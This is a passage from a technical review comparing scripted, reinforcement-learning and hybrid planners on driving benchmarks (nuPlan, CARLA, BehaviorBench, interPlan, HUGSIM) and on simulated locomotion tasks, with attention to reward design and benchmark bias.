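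The replacement in *CaRL* has a single source of reward:

$$r_t = \Delta_t \prod_i p_i - T$$

Here $\Delta_t$ is the percentage of the route that the car covers in one time step. Each $p_i$ is 1 in normal driving and falls towards 0 for faults such as speeding or harsh braking. $T$ is 1 for a collision or a red-light violation and 0 otherwise. A collision lowers the total reward by more than $T$, because it also ends the episode. A car that crashes after 40 per cent of its route can no longer earn the other 60 points.

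This reward gives the agent less guidance, and with small batches of experience it worked worse than Roach's. On a CARLA test with a maximum score of 100, PPO scored 21 with the simple reward and 34 with Roach's when each update used 256 samples. With 1,024 samples per update, the simple reward reached 38 and Roach's fell to 2, because the agent had learned not to drive on many routes. Large batches matter because they let many simulators run in parallel. Training on 300 million samples instead of 10 million, with even larger batches, raised the score from 31 to 64.

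For nuPlan, the researchers trained the agent on 500 million samples and added a constant bonus to the reward for each moment without a serious failure. nuPlan scenarios run for the full 15 seconds even if the car has finished its route, and without the bonus the agent rushed to the end and avoided collisions less reliably. The resulting planner has two million parameters and scored 90.60. It takes 14 milliseconds per decision, compared with 104 for PDM-Closed. It outscored PDM-Closed after the researchers matched the reward to nuPlan's formula and doubled the training.

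Gigaflow, which Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues introduced in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), trains one policy by having it control all the vehicles in a scene, so the traffic improves as the agent does. It trained on synthetic maps without any nuPlan data and scored 93.8. *CaRL* puts Gigaflow's training at a trillion samples, a thousand times as many as the best CaRL planner used, but estimates that the two needed similar computing power because Gigaflow's simulator is fast.

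TerraZero also learns by self-play, on nuPlan's real street maps with randomly placed traffic. Its policy has about 3.5 million parameters and was trained on 16 graphics cards. Wu and colleagues were concerned that a policy might learn habits that work only with copies of itself, so they gave each agent different reward weights and vehicle dynamics and added scripted road users. These include cautious and assertive IDM drivers and planners modelled on PDM-Closed, along with parked cars, construction zones and jaywalking pedestrians.

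TerraZero uses no scripted planner during the test, but it was trained partly with scripts. It also trained with the same kind of simulated driver that the reactive test uses. CaRL did too, with IDM traffic in about half of its training scenarios.

Self-play may not be essential. *DriveZero* compared a planner that trained as the only learning driver with versions in which the same policy also controlled up to ten other vehicles. The self-play versions scored between 93.7 and 95.2 on Val14's two closed-loop tests, but their average across six evaluations was about the same as the single driver's, even with twice as many training updates.

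Self-play doesn't reliably produce a good driver either. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes policies that used Gigaflow's ideas on a map of Tartu, in Estonia. They fell short of Gigaflow's results on CARLA and Waymax, another driving simulator. They ignored stop signs, exploited the reward at traffic-light stop lines and relied too heavily on other drivers to cooperate. The successful planners all had a very large amount of closed-loop practice and a reward without obvious loopholes.

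### Where the extra points come from

The component scores show that the RL planners beat PDM-Closed in different ways. All figures are for reactive traffic, and higher is better.

| Component | PDM-Closed | CaRL | CaRL, matched reward | Gigaflow | TerraZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision | 97.90 | 97.05 | 97.09 | 98.4 | 99.02 |
| Time to collision | 93.83 | 92.31 | 93.29 | 93.8 | 95.62 |
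| Progress | 90.26 | 91.30 | 93.56 | 93.6 | 92.91 |
| Stays on the road | 99.46 | 99.91 | 100.00 | 99.7 | 99.37 |
| Driving direction | 99.96 | 99.15 | 99.91 | 99.6 | 99.51 |
| Speed limit | 99.83 | 99.36 | 99.17 | 99.9 | 99.27 |
| Comfort | 94.72 | 88.55 | 97.05 | 96.4 | 97.94 |
| **Total** | **92.13** | **90.60** | **93.12** | **93.8** | **94.19** |

The CaRL planner with the matched reward has a higher total score than PDM-Closed, but it lost more scenario points to at-fault collisions (32.5 versus 23.5). Its lead comes mostly from faster progress and partly from better scores for comfort and staying on the road. A paper could truthfully report that this planner outperformed the best script on a safety benchmark, but readers might well conclude that it crashed less.

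By nuPlan's formula, fewer collisions account for roughly 1.1 points of TerraZero's 2.06-point lead over PDM-Closed. Faster progress adds about 0.8, longer times to collision 0.5 and comfort 0.4, while small losses on the other components subtract about 0.7.

Researchers can adjust TerraZero after training through inputs that include 19 reward weights and four numbers describing how the vehicle handles. Wu and colleagues set these inputs separately for each benchmark and supplied goals in the test the same way as in training. *CaRL* notes that Gigaflow also needs its reward inputs tuned before it drives well.

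Tuning a planner for its task is legitimate, and these inputs play much the same role as IDM's desired speed. But Wu and colleagues don't say which scenarios they used to choose the values. If they used Val14, some of the 94.19 could be maximisation bias. They also didn't give PDM-Closed the same tuning. The figures they list for it are identical to those in *CaRL*, which used the published 2023 code.

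### A stricter brake

The best evidence on what PDM-Closed could do with more tuning comes from Mosaic, a hybrid that runs it alongside FlowDrive*, a learned planner that already has some scripted post-processing. At each step, a shared check rejects any path that leads to an at-fault collision within two seconds. A scoring formula then picks the better remaining path. If both are rejected, the car makes an emergency stop.

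Both planners already had a check of this kind, but it worked only below 5 m/s and braked at 4.05 m/s², which is nuPlan's limit for comfortable braking. Le Large and colleagues made it work at every speed and raised the braking to 8 m/s². They tested the new check on each planner alone and on the pair.

| Configuration | Reactive score | At-fault collisions | Scenarios with a score of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
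| PDM-Closed, original check | 92.18 | 25 | 35 |
| PDM-Closed, stricter check | 92.37 | 17 | 28 |
| FlowDrive*, original check | 92.96 | 25 | 32 |
| FlowDrive*, stricter check | 93.37 | 15 | 23 |
| Both planners, no check | 92.82 | 40 | 38 |
| Both planners, stricter check | 94.18 | 16 | 17 |

Combining the planners improved the score but did not further reduce collisions, which had already fallen to 15 and 17 with one planner and the stricter check. The combination helps because the two planners fail in different places. Both proposed an unsafe path in only 0.12 per cent of time steps, so one of them nearly always had an acceptable alternative.

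Changing two settings in PDM-Closed's emergency brake removed about a third of its collisions (second row), which is the important result for comparing scripts with learned agents. The total score rose by only 0.19 points, which may be why nobody tuning for the total had made the change.

The change also puts TerraZero's safety lead in doubt. By the earlier estimate, TerraZero had between 11 and 22 at-fault collisions, and PDM-Closed with the stricter brake had 17. The published averages are not enough to tell which planner has fewer at-fault collisions. If Le Large and colleagues chose the new settings by looking at Val14 results, 17 may be slightly too low, but TerraZero's inputs may have been chosen the same way.

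Val14 may not be able to settle the question. Le Large and colleagues examined Mosaic's 16 remaining collisions and judged that no planner could have avoided ten of them. Five of those ten scenarios start with the car in a collision or about to have one, and the other five involve phantom or unstable objects in the recorded data. If they are right, the best planners are already close to the lowest collision count possible on the benchmark.

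TerraZero's lead in total score looks more secure, because PDM-Closed is still 1.8 points behind with the stricter brake. Wu and colleagues also list a version called SPDM, which scored 92.28 with 15 proposals and 91.60 with 60, so adding proposals is not an easy way to close the gap.

Ghosh and colleagues made larger changes to the scripted planner. Their version, RAD, searches for a new route at every step, considers neighbouring lanes, and relaxes some traffic rules when something blocks the way. It also uses a library of typical paths from recorded human driving, so it is not purely hand-written. They report that it beats PDM-Closed on Val14.

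On Test14-Hard, a harder nuPlan test, RAD scored 80.5 in reactive traffic, PDM-Closed 75.2 and the best purely learned planner in the same comparison 70.8. The test consists of scenarios in which PDM-Closed fails, so almost any different planner has an advantage over it. RAD's lead over the learned planners is more informative, because the scenarios weren't chosen to be hard for them. But the learned planners in that comparison were all trained mainly by imitation. The self-play versions in *DriveZero* all scored above 87 on the same test, higher than RAD and every hybrid that Ghosh and colleagues list.

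Newer hybrids haven't beaten Mosaic on Val14 either. Wu and colleagues report a score of 92.92 for G2DP, a 2026 hybrid that adds rule-based refinement to a learned planner. TerraZero and Mosaic differ much more on interactive tests, which the next section covers.

### CARLA, where the script knows what is coming

A scripted planner still led *CaRL*'s 2025 comparison on CARLA. The test, longest6 v2, has 36 routes of one to two kilometres through six towns. Each route has 5 to 21 staged dangers of seven types, such as another car running a red light. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for every infraction.

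| Planner | Kind | Driving score | Route completed (%) | Vehicle collision rate | Pedestrian collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite | scripted | 73 | 100 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| CaRL | RL | 64 | 82 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| PlanT | imitation | 62 | 96 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| Roach | RL | 22 | 77 | 2.42 | 0.45 |
| Think2Drive | RL | 7 | 39 | 2.55 | 0.97 |

All five planners receive the true positions of other road users. PDM-Lite also receives information from the simulator about which staged danger is coming and with what settings, and it has special rules for some of these dangers. No real car could have this advance information. *CaRL* suggests treating PDM-Lite as a tool for producing training data rather than as a competing planner.

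The comparison didn't include PDM-Lite without the advance notice, so the notice's effect on the nine-point lead is unknown. PlanT, which learned by copying PDM-Lite's driving but doesn't receive the notice, scored 11 points lower. The missing notice may explain part of that gap, but some of it must come from imperfect copying. CaRL was also prepared for the test, because it had trained on the same seven types of danger and in the same towns.

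PDM-Lite also drove more slowly than CaRL, the other leading planner. It averaged 12.5 km/h to CaRL's 16.4 and committed 4.5 times as many minimum-speed infractions. Slower driving may explain some of its lower collision rate. A fair test would raise PDM-Lite's speed to match CaRL's and then compare their collisions.

CaRL's failures are partly due to how CARLA scores collisions. CaRL often misses motorway exits, which is a real fault and lowers its route completion. Cars running red lights also often hit it from behind, and CARLA counts rear-end collisions against the car in front.

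The low scores of the older RL planners need similar care. Roach scored 22 with its published training settings. With PPO settings borrowed from Atari games and a small change in how it picks actions, it reached 34 on the same 10 million samples, so 12 points of CaRL's 42-point lead over the published version come from tuning. Think2Drive's code is not public, so *CaRL* rebuilt it with several inferred settings. Its score of 7 may therefore be due to the reconstruction as much as the method.

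## Driving planners when the traffic or the perception changes

On Val14, IDM controls the surrounding cars, and every planner is given their exact positions. Human drivers vary far more than IDM does, and a real car must detect its surroundings with sensors. If the ranking of planners changes with the traffic or the perception, it depends as much on the test as on the planners.

### Eight kinds of traffic

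BehaviorBench, which Distelzweig and colleagues released in May 2026, tests planners on the same roads with different drivers around them. Its scenes start from recordings by Waymo, a robotaxi company. The random split contains 1,000 randomly chosen scenes. For the interactive split, the researchers scored each scene on features such as how many vehicles crossed the recorded car's path and how long a collision was less than three seconds away. They halved the score if the car needed neither a turn nor a lane change, then kept the 1,000 highest-scoring scenes.

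The surrounding cars have eight settings. In three of them, the cars follow IDM, a PPO policy trained by self-play, or a network called SMART that imitates recorded drivers. In a fourth, they replay their own recordings and don't react to anything. In the other four, they follow another PPO network, which takes its reward weights as an input. Changing the weights makes it drive aggressively, normally or cautiously, and the last setting mixes the three styles. The table shows the average scores out of 100.

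| Traffic | Interactive: PDM-Closed | Interactive: PPO | Interactive: hybrid | Random: PDM-Closed | Random: PPO | Random: hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 24.1 | 45.1 | 57.1 | 63.9 | 58.1 | 69.1 |
| Self-play PPO | 29.2 | 59.5 | 74.0 | 67.1 | 64.6 | 75.4 |
| SMART | 30.4 | 47.2 | 62.9 | 61.1 | 56.8 | 68.2 |
| Replayed recordings | 20.7 | 37.1 | 52.4 | 56.9 | 53.4 | 65.1 |
| Aggressive | 20.8 | 46.5 | 53.2 | 55.4 | 58.0 | 63.3 |
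| Normal | 14.0 | 42.6 | 47.0 | 53.6 | 55.3 | 61.7 |
| Cautious | 8.4 | 40.1 | 39.1 | 47.7 | 52.3 | 55.5 |
| Mixed styles | 12.7 | 42.6 | 44.9 | 51.6 | 55.4 | 60.3 |

On interactive scenes, PPO beats PDM-Closed in all eight kinds of traffic. On random scenes, PDM-Closed leads by almost 6 points in IDM traffic, but PPO leads by almost 5 among cautious drivers. PPO's four wins on random scenes are weaker evidence than four independent wins would be, because the same network drives the traffic in all four. That network also learned by self-play, so its driving may resemble the traffic the PPO planner trained in.

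PDM-Closed scores badly on interactive scenes mostly because it doesn't reach its goal, which gives a run a score of zero. The next table shows arrivals and crashes separately for those scenes. Its PPO and hybrid figures seem to come from one of the three training runs, which did slightly better than average.

| Traffic | PDM-Closed: at-fault collisions | PDM-Closed: goals reached | PPO: at-fault collisions | PPO: goals reached | Hybrid: at-fault collisions | Hybrid: goals reached |
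|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 1.7% | 25% | 4.0% | 80% | 0.8% | 77% |
| Self-play PPO | 0.9% | 31% | 0.5% | 97% | 0.3% | 95% |
| Cautious | 6.9% | 9% | 5.1% | 70% | 3.6% | 60% |
| Replayed recordings | 3.1% | 21% | 21.2% | 64% | 11.5% | 70% |

In IDM traffic, PDM-Closed caused fewer than half as many collisions as PPO, but it has little chance of hitting anyone when it waits at a junction until time runs out. Per 100 goals reached, PDM-Closed caused about seven collisions, compared with about five for PPO and one for the hybrid.

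PDM-Closed also can't change lanes, and the interactive split favours scenes that require a turn or a lane change. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?*, an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, had already added lane changes to PDM-Closed, but BehaviorBench doesn't test that version. Its comparison therefore shows that PPO beats a lane-following script, but not that it beats the best script available. The benchmark also has no traffic lights or stop signs yet.

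### When the hybrid hands over control

The hybrid has the highest score in 15 of the 16 combinations of traffic and split. When all 15 of PDM-Closed's paths score zero, the hybrid takes the PPO policy's eight most probable actions and simulates each for one second, assuming that the other cars keep their speed and direction. It then carries out the action that scores best under the benchmark's own formula.

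PPO on its own runs without this simulation, so the hybrid's lead over PPO could come from the script, the check on PPO's actions, or both. Distelzweig and colleagues found that the score jumps once the check covers even the next tenth of a second. They didn't test PPO with the check but without the script, a comparison that would have separated the two effects.

nuPlan's simulator was too slow for these trial runs, so there the hybrid simply used PPO's most likely action. On interPlan, a set of 80 rare situations built from nuPlan recordings, it scored 43.2, compared with 42.1 for PPO and 41.7 for PDM-Closed. The tests differ in other ways too, but it looks as though much of the hybrid's large gain on BehaviorBench depends on checking PPO's actions before using them.

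### Learning to drive among copies

On the interactive scenes, the PPO planner caused a collision in 0.5 per cent of runs among copies of itself and in roughly 4 to 5 per cent among the other reactive drivers. Its 21 per cent rate among replayed recordings is somewhat inflated, because some of the recorded drivers would have braked in reality.

More training didn't help. Distelzweig and colleagues trained a network for 100 billion steps and tested saved versions along the way. When the network drove among copies of itself, its collision rate stayed close to zero, but in IDM traffic the rate remained about ten times as high and showed no steady improvement. A more detailed reward, which also covered comfort and lane position, widened the gap.

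They suggest Gigaflow's remedy, which is to give the drivers in training different reward weights so that the policy meets more varied behaviour. Their own results give this only limited support. They trained the network behind the aggressive, normal and cautious drivers this way, but its normal style still caused collisions in 3.7 per cent of interactive scenes with IDM traffic, compared with 4.0 per cent for the ordinary PPO policy. Scale could explain the difference from Gigaflow. At the normal style's average speed of 9 m/s, 100 billion steps cover roughly 90 million kilometres, compared with Gigaflow's 1.6 billion.

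The Tartu project in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* followed Gigaflow's recipe with networks a tenth the size and a map with 436 kilometres of lanes. Tartu's two policies scored 29 and 30 on a CARLA test where Gigaflow scored 93 out of 100. Collisions explain little of the shortfall. One policy, a transformer, hit other vehicles about as rarely as Gigaflow did, but it often ran red lights and sometimes left its route or got stuck.

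The researchers watched 110 of the transformer's red-light violations and attributed about 84 per cent to a difference in rules. In those cases the car had already crossed the stop line when the light turned red, but CARLA also penalises a car that hasn't fully entered the junction by then. In the other 16 per cent, the car drove around the stop line through the oncoming lane, which the policy had learned to do because the training simulator drew stop lines across the incoming lane only.

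Another of their tests shows how cooperation between copies of a policy can be mistaken for good driving. The policy drove two cars toward a junction on a collision course, with a stop line in front of one of them. None of the 63 pairs collided, but in 59 per cent of them the car on the main road gave way to the car that should have waited. When the researchers hid the stop lines, the yielding changed in only one case. The policy had learned to avoid its copies without learning who has priority, and a human on the main road would expect the other car to wait.

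This isn't a clean repetition of Gigaflow, because the map, the networks and the amount of training differed. Gigaflow had also trained on maps derived from CARLA's, so the CARLA test suited it better. Still, a self-play policy's low collision rate among its own copies is poor evidence of how it will behave among other drivers.

### Traffic that imitates people

*nuPlan-R* replaces nuPlan's IDM cars with a network trained on recorded traffic. To save computing time, the network controls only the cars most likely to interact with the planner, and the rest repeat their recorded movements. The table gives scores on two sets of nuPlan scenarios, Test14-random and Test14-hard.

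| Planner | Kind | Random, IDM traffic | Random, learned traffic | Hard, IDM traffic | Hard, learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | scripted | 91.6 | 90.6 | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| IDM | scripted | 72.4 | 70.8 | 62.3 | 57.5 |
| Diffusion Planner | imitation | 83.2 | 88.5 | 68.8 | 75.7 |
| PlanTF | imitation | 78.9 | 85.0 | 60.3 | 73.4 |
| RasterModel | imitation | 68.6 | 66.3 | 52.4 | 51.1 |
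| Recorded human path | replay | 75.9 | 94.3 | 68.8 | 85.9 |

Learned traffic lowers the scores of both scripted planners. It raises the scores of four of the five imitation learners tested, including two not shown in the table; the exception is RasterModel. On the random set, PDM-Closed still scores highest, but its lead over Diffusion Planner shrinks from 8.4 points to 2.2. On the hard set, Diffusion Planner and PlanTF both overtake it.

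*nuPlan-R* concludes that IDM traffic had inflated the scripted planners' scores. This is probably right, but the new learned traffic may inflate the scores of planners that imitate humans. The recorded human path scores 17 to 18 points higher in the new traffic, which suggests that the learned cars stay close to what the recorded cars did. This makes the traffic more realistic, and it also helps any planner that drives as the recorded human did. In *CaRL*'s tests, plain replay had shrunk PDM-Closed's lead over Diffusion Planner by almost as much as the learned traffic does. *nuPlan-R* tested no planners trained by RL, so the effect on planners such as TerraZero is unknown.

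### A test built from one planner's failures

Test14-hard contains the 20 scenarios of each of 14 types on which PDM-Closed did worst, out of many tested, so the set can't be used to rank PDM-Closed fairly against other planners.

Suppose two planners each fail in 10 out of 100 scenarios, with no failures in common. On a hard set made of the first planner's failures, the first planner scores zero and the second gets a perfect score. Using the second planner's failures would reverse the result. In practice the planners share some failures, which reduces the bias against the planner whose failures were used but doesn't remove it.

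Many failures also have little to do with driving skill, so a set of scenarios chosen for low scores will include many such failures. Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024), in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, examined the 51 Val14 scenarios in which PDM-Closed scored below 60. In 20 of them, simulation errors caused the low score, for example because the car started off the road or an object suddenly appeared in front of it. In another eight, IDM cars did something unrealistically dangerous, such as running a red light. Only 13 were ordinary planning failures, like getting stuck at a stop line. The remaining ten were collisions with pedestrians or during merges, where the simulated road users often don't react.

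The bias may also explain part of the reversal under learned traffic. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) collects results in which PDM-Closed scores 65.1 on Test14-hard with replayed traffic and 75.2 with IDM traffic, while on Val14 the two scores differ by less than a point. Test14-hard would show such a gap if its makers chose the scenarios using replayed traffic, since some of the failures would disappear once the other cars behaved differently. Learned traffic that stays close to the recordings would bring those failures back, and PDM-Closed's 67.3 in *nuPlan-R* is close to its 65.1 with replayed traffic.

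BehaviorBench's interactive split avoids this kind of bias because its makers selected scenes from the recordings alone, without running any planner.

### Construction sites, accidents and lane changes

Hallgarten and colleagues built interPlan by adding obstacles, pedestrians or new destinations to nuPlan scenes. It has ten scenarios of each of eight types: a construction site, an accident, a jaywalking pedestrian, a parked car to edge around, a parked car to overtake through the oncoming lane, and lane changes in light, medium and heavy traffic. A car that gets stuck behind an obstacle scores zero. In the lane-change scenarios, scoring uses a weighted average that includes the share of required lane changes the car completes.

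| Planner | Kind | interPlan | Val14, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Planner | imitation | 25.8 | 82.8 |
| IDM | scripted | 31 | 77.3 |
| PDM-Closed | scripted | 42 | 92.1 |
| PPO from BehaviorBench | RL | 42.1 | 67.2 |
| FlowDrive* | hybrid | 44.1 | 93.0 |
| Mosaic | hybrid | 54.1 | 94.2 |
| SPDM, 60 proposals | scripted | 63.7 | 91.6 |
| TerraZero | RL | 70.9 | 94.2 |

PDM-Closed scored 42 overall, the highest of the eight existing planners that Hallgarten and colleagues tested in 2024, although it never reached the target lane in the lane-change scenarios. It averaged 62 in those scenarios because it drove safely and comfortably in the wrong lane, and they contributed more than half of its overall score. IDM with an added lane-change rule reached the target lane 52 per cent of the time but avoided collisions in only 80 per cent of the scenarios. It scored 31 overall, the same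 as plain IDM.

Much of PDM-Closed's weakness on interPlan came from not considering lane changes. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* describes SPDM, which adds paths into neighbouring lanes to the script's list of proposals. With 60 proposals, SPDM scored 63.7. PDM-Closed scored 43.0 with 60 proposals of its usual kind, so the improvement came from the new manoeuvres and not from the longer list. A learned planner that scored 55 would have comfortably beaten PDM-Closed but lost to SPDM, a script with only a few more lines of code.

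Mosaic and TerraZero are tied on Val14 but almost 17 points apart on interPlan. Mosaic, the hybrid by Le Large and colleagues, can choose only between the paths that its two planners propose, and those planners score 41 and 44 on their own. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that interPlan's situations resemble scenes TerraZero had trained on. SPDM, the other leading planner, likewise had rules written for manoeuvres that interPlan requires.

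TerraZero leads SPDM by 7.2 points, equivalent to about six of the 80 scenarios. If most scenarios end either very well or at zero, each planner's score has a standard error of around five points, so the lead isn't secure. TerraZero also scored 71.3 on a larger set of 335 interPlan scenarios, but SPDM has no published result on that set.

Wu and colleagues argue that SPDM has a "tuning tax" because its best settings differ between benchmarks. The tax is small, since going from 15 proposals to 60 raises its interPlan score by 21.7 points and lowers its Val14 score by only 0.7. TerraZero's own inputs also differ between the two benchmarks.

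### Sixteen scripted planners with a learned model's perception

All the driving tests so far in this section give the planner the true position of every road user. Look tested scripted planners without that advantage. He used UniAD, a learned driving model that turns camera images into a list of detected objects, forecasts of where they will go and a map of the drivable road. UniAD's learned planner uses these to choose six points for the car to follow over the next three seconds. Look kept the perception frozen and replaced only the planner, so every planner had to deal with the same mistaken or missing detections.

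The tests ran in HUGSIM, a simulator that renders camera images from 3D reconstructions of real drives and inserts extra cars. It has 436 scenarios. The driving score is the share of the route completed multiplied by an average mark for avoiding collisions, staying on the road, keeping a safe time to collision, and driving comfortably.

Each of Look's sixteen planners combines one of four ways of finding a path with one of four ways of driving along it. All the methods are standard in robotics. The simplest path is a reference line that follows the road and ignores obstacles. A\* searches a grid for the best path around them, hybrid A\* builds its path from arcs that a car can steer, and RRT\* grows a tree of randomly sampled paths.

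A lattice planner drives along the path by sampling many smooth trajectories and choosing the best-scoring one that avoids a collision. The optimisation method starts from several rough trajectories and improves each one step by step. A speed search keeps the path fixed and chooses only the speed. The dynamic window approach tests the arcs the car could begin within the next half second.

UniAD's own planner scored 32.0.

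| Path | Lattice | Optimisation | Speed search | Dynamic window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference line | 34.9 | 35.6 | 29.5 | 31.5 |
| A\* | 35.9 | 33.8 | 26.2 | 35.7 |
| Hybrid A\* | 35.1 | 41.8 | 30.7 | 33.9 |
| RRT\* | 30.7 | 41.0 | 31.2 | 28.0 |

Nine scripted planners beat UniAD's planner and seven did worse. The scripted planners scored 33.5 on average, only 1.5 points more than UniAD's. The best, hybrid A\* with optimisation, scored 9.7 points more than UniAD's.

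| Inserted car | Gain (± one standard error) | Hybrid A\* with optimisation | UniAD's planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | +18.8 ± 4.2 | 45.4 | 26.6 |
| Oncoming | +17.8 ± 4.1 | 30.3 | 12.5 |
| Crossing | +15.1 ± 8.0 | 37.1 | 22.0 |
| Same direction | +10.8 ± 3.4 | 54.9 | 44.0 |
| Several types | +9.8 ± 5.4 | 30.9 | 21.1 |
| None | +8.1 ± 3.0 | 67.4 | 59.3 |
| Steers at the test car | −1.0 ± 2.8 | 12.9 | 13.9 |

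The script improves most on UniAD's planner where an explicit check should help. It treats most standing cars as obstacles to go around, and it compares its planned position with each moving car's forecast position at every time step. UniAD's planner hit the standing car in 31 of 80 scenarios, and the script hit it in 13. The script does no better than UniAD's planner when a car steers at the test car, because UniAD's forecast doesn't include the turn and the script therefore checks its plan against the wrong positions.

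Running both planners on the same perception also helps to locate the cause of a crash. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. The script completed the route in 31 of these, so UniAD's perception was good enough to avoid the crash. Both planners hit a car in another 131, where the cause could be the perception or the planner. Look didn't repeat the runs with the cars' true positions, which would have helped to show which was at fault.

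### How far to trust the 41.8

Look picked the best of sixteen planners by its score on the test, which invites maximisation bias. Each gain has a standard error of about 1.5 points. If all sixteen planners had the same true gain of 1.5, the best would still show a gain of about 4 by luck. The best planner actually gained 9.7, and RRT\* with optimisation gained 9.0, so luck is unlikely to explain most of the gain. The standard errors may be larger than stated, though, because many scenarios are variants of the same recorded scenes.

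The winner would have been hard to pick in advance. Look tuned the planners by random search on nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives, and used the same settings on HUGSIM. On nuScenes, the lattice planner on the reference line stayed closest to the human driver's path, and hybrid A\* with optimisation came sixth. A team that had chosen its planner by that measure would have gained 2.8 points on HUGSIM. Tuning the sixteen planners for HUGSIM might have raised the scores of several. The speed search, for instance, barely accelerated from its starting speed with the nuScenes settings.

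Caution accounts for some of the gains. All sixteen scripts collided less often per step than UniAD's planner, but only the best two also completed more of the route. The best script also starts more slowly, reaching 2.2 m/s after one second against 3.5 m/s for UniAD's planner. Look grouped the scenarios by the speed difference between these two planners and found the largest gain, 14.6 points, where they drove at almost the same speed. Where the script was much slower, the gain was only 4.0 points. This is fairly good evidence that caution isn't the main cause of the best script's gains, although slowing UniAD's planner down and retesting it would be a more direct check.

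A more serious problem is that HUGSIM ignores driving direction, so a planner can pass a standing car through the oncoming lane without penalty. nuPlan does penalise this, and Look found there that searched paths tend to cut corners through the oncoming lane. With true positions and a detailed map, hybrid A\* with optimisation scored 81.6 on Val14 with replayed traffic, while the lattice planner on the mapped route scored 90.0. The best planner on HUGSIM may therefore lead partly because HUGSIM doesn't penalise driving on the wrong side. Look doesn't report how often that planner did so.

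UniAD dates from 2023, and newer learned models do better. On the same 436 scenarios, WA-JEPA scored 44.9, three points above the best script, while DrivoR scored 35.3. WA-JEPA led clearly in the easy and medium scenarios, but the script led in the hard ones, 34.8 to 30.6. On other versions of HUGSIM, *DriveZero*'s planner scored 42.6, a variant trained with more simulated data scored 48.7, and TerraTransfer++, which trained on HUGSIM's own images, scored 54.7. UniAD's score ranges from 25.7 to 34.5 across these versions, so only the largest differences between models tested on different versions are meaningful.

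These comparisons test whole systems, so they don't show whether WA-JEPA plans better than the script or only has better perception than UniAD. Look's method could distinguish the two for any learned model that outputs its detections, but so far he has applied it only to UniAD.

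## Robots that walk, navigate and hold position

Several comparisons outside driving used real machines, where a bad controller can make a robot fall over, hit furniture or break a gear. The scripted controllers also vary far more than in driving, from a walking pattern with seven adjustable numbers to a balloon controller that engineers had refined for years.

### Walking to a fixed rhythm

Much RL research uses a physics simulator called MuJoCo, in which simulated bodies learn to move forward. They include the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker and a full Humanoid. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, showed that these tasks don't need a neural network. Their controller multiplies the sensor readings by a matrix $M$ and uses the result as the motor commands. Training starts with $M = 0$ and repeats one update:

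$$M \leftarrow M + \frac{\alpha}{b\,\sigma_R}\sum_{k=1}^{b}\big[r(M+\nu\delta_k) - r(M-\nu\delta_k)\big]\,\delta_k$$

Each $\delta_k$ is a random matrix. The method runs the robot once with a little of $\delta_k$ added to $M$ and once with the same amount subtracted, then moves $M$ towards whichever version earned the higher reward $r$. The constant $\nu$ sets how much of $\delta_k$ is added or subtracted, and $\alpha$ sets how far $M$ moves. The spread of the rewards is $\sigma_R$, and $b$ is the number of random matrices used.

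After a million simulation steps, this method scored 3,047 on Hopper, compared with about 2,300 for PPO. On Walker it scored 894, while PPO scored about 3,500. Mania and colleagues chose the settings using the same three random seeds that they reported, so maximisation bias probably raised these scores. When they ran the method with those settings on 100 other seeds, it succeeded 20 per cent of the time on Walker and about 70 per cent on the other tasks.

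The matrix has 33 entries for Hopper but more than 6,000 for Humanoid, and nobody wrote a rule for walking. The result is therefore stronger evidence of how easy the benchmark is than of how good a script can be.

The reward also combines staying upright with speed. In Humanoid, the robot gets a bonus of 5 points for every step it stays up, so a robot that stands still for 1,000 steps scores nearly 5,000. One earlier study used 2,500 as its threshold for success. Mania and colleagues raised theirs to 6,000 and removed the bonus during training, because their method kept finding policies that stood still.

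Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, tested something much closer to a script. Each joint swings back and forth on a timer:

$$q_i(t) = a_i \sin(\theta_i(t) + \varphi_i) + b_i, \qquad \dot\theta_i = \begin{cases}\omega_{\text{swing}} & \text{if } \sin(\theta_i+\varphi_i) > 0\\ \omega_{\text{stance}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

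Here $q_i$ is the target angle of joint $i$, $a_i$ is the size of its swing, $b_i$ its midpoint and $\varphi_i$ its timing relative to the other joints. The two frequencies, which all joints share, let a leg move quickly through the air and slowly on the ground. Hopper needs seven numbers. Swimmer, a chain of three links, needs only a frequency and a delay between its two joints. An automatic search chose the numbers for each task, with the same budget of a million steps that each RL algorithm got for training.

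| Task | SAC | PPO | Random search | Oscillators | Oscillators, 3 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,514 | 796 | 1,241 | 1,235 | 2,130 |
| HalfCheetah | 10,538 | 1,770 | 2,195 | 2,400 | 4,003 |
| Hopper | 4,039 | 1,817 | 2,538 | 1,241 | 2,056 |
| Swimmer | 240 | 334 | 267 | 356 | 357 |
| Walker | 3,192 | 1,817 | 444 | 1,508 | 2,500 |

SAC, the strongest RL algorithm in the comparison, beat the oscillators on every task except Swimmer, and scored more than four times as high on HalfCheetah. The oscillators roughly matched PPO, but PPO may not have performed at its best. Its settings came from the original paper, with one change for Swimmer, while the search tuned the oscillators for each task. Raffin and colleagues also list identical PPO scores and errors for Hopper and Walker, so one of the two is probably a copying mistake. The older PPO score for Walker that Mania and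 colleagues used was almost twice as high.

Sensor faults changed the ranking. Raffin and colleagues added noise to one sensor reading, set it to zero or fixed it at a large value. SAC's score fell quickly, and the other RL algorithms also got worse. The oscillators' score didn't change, because they run on a timer and don't use the robot's state. The oscillators got worse when random pushes of 5 newtons hit the robot about 50 times per run, and they can't get the robot up after a fall.

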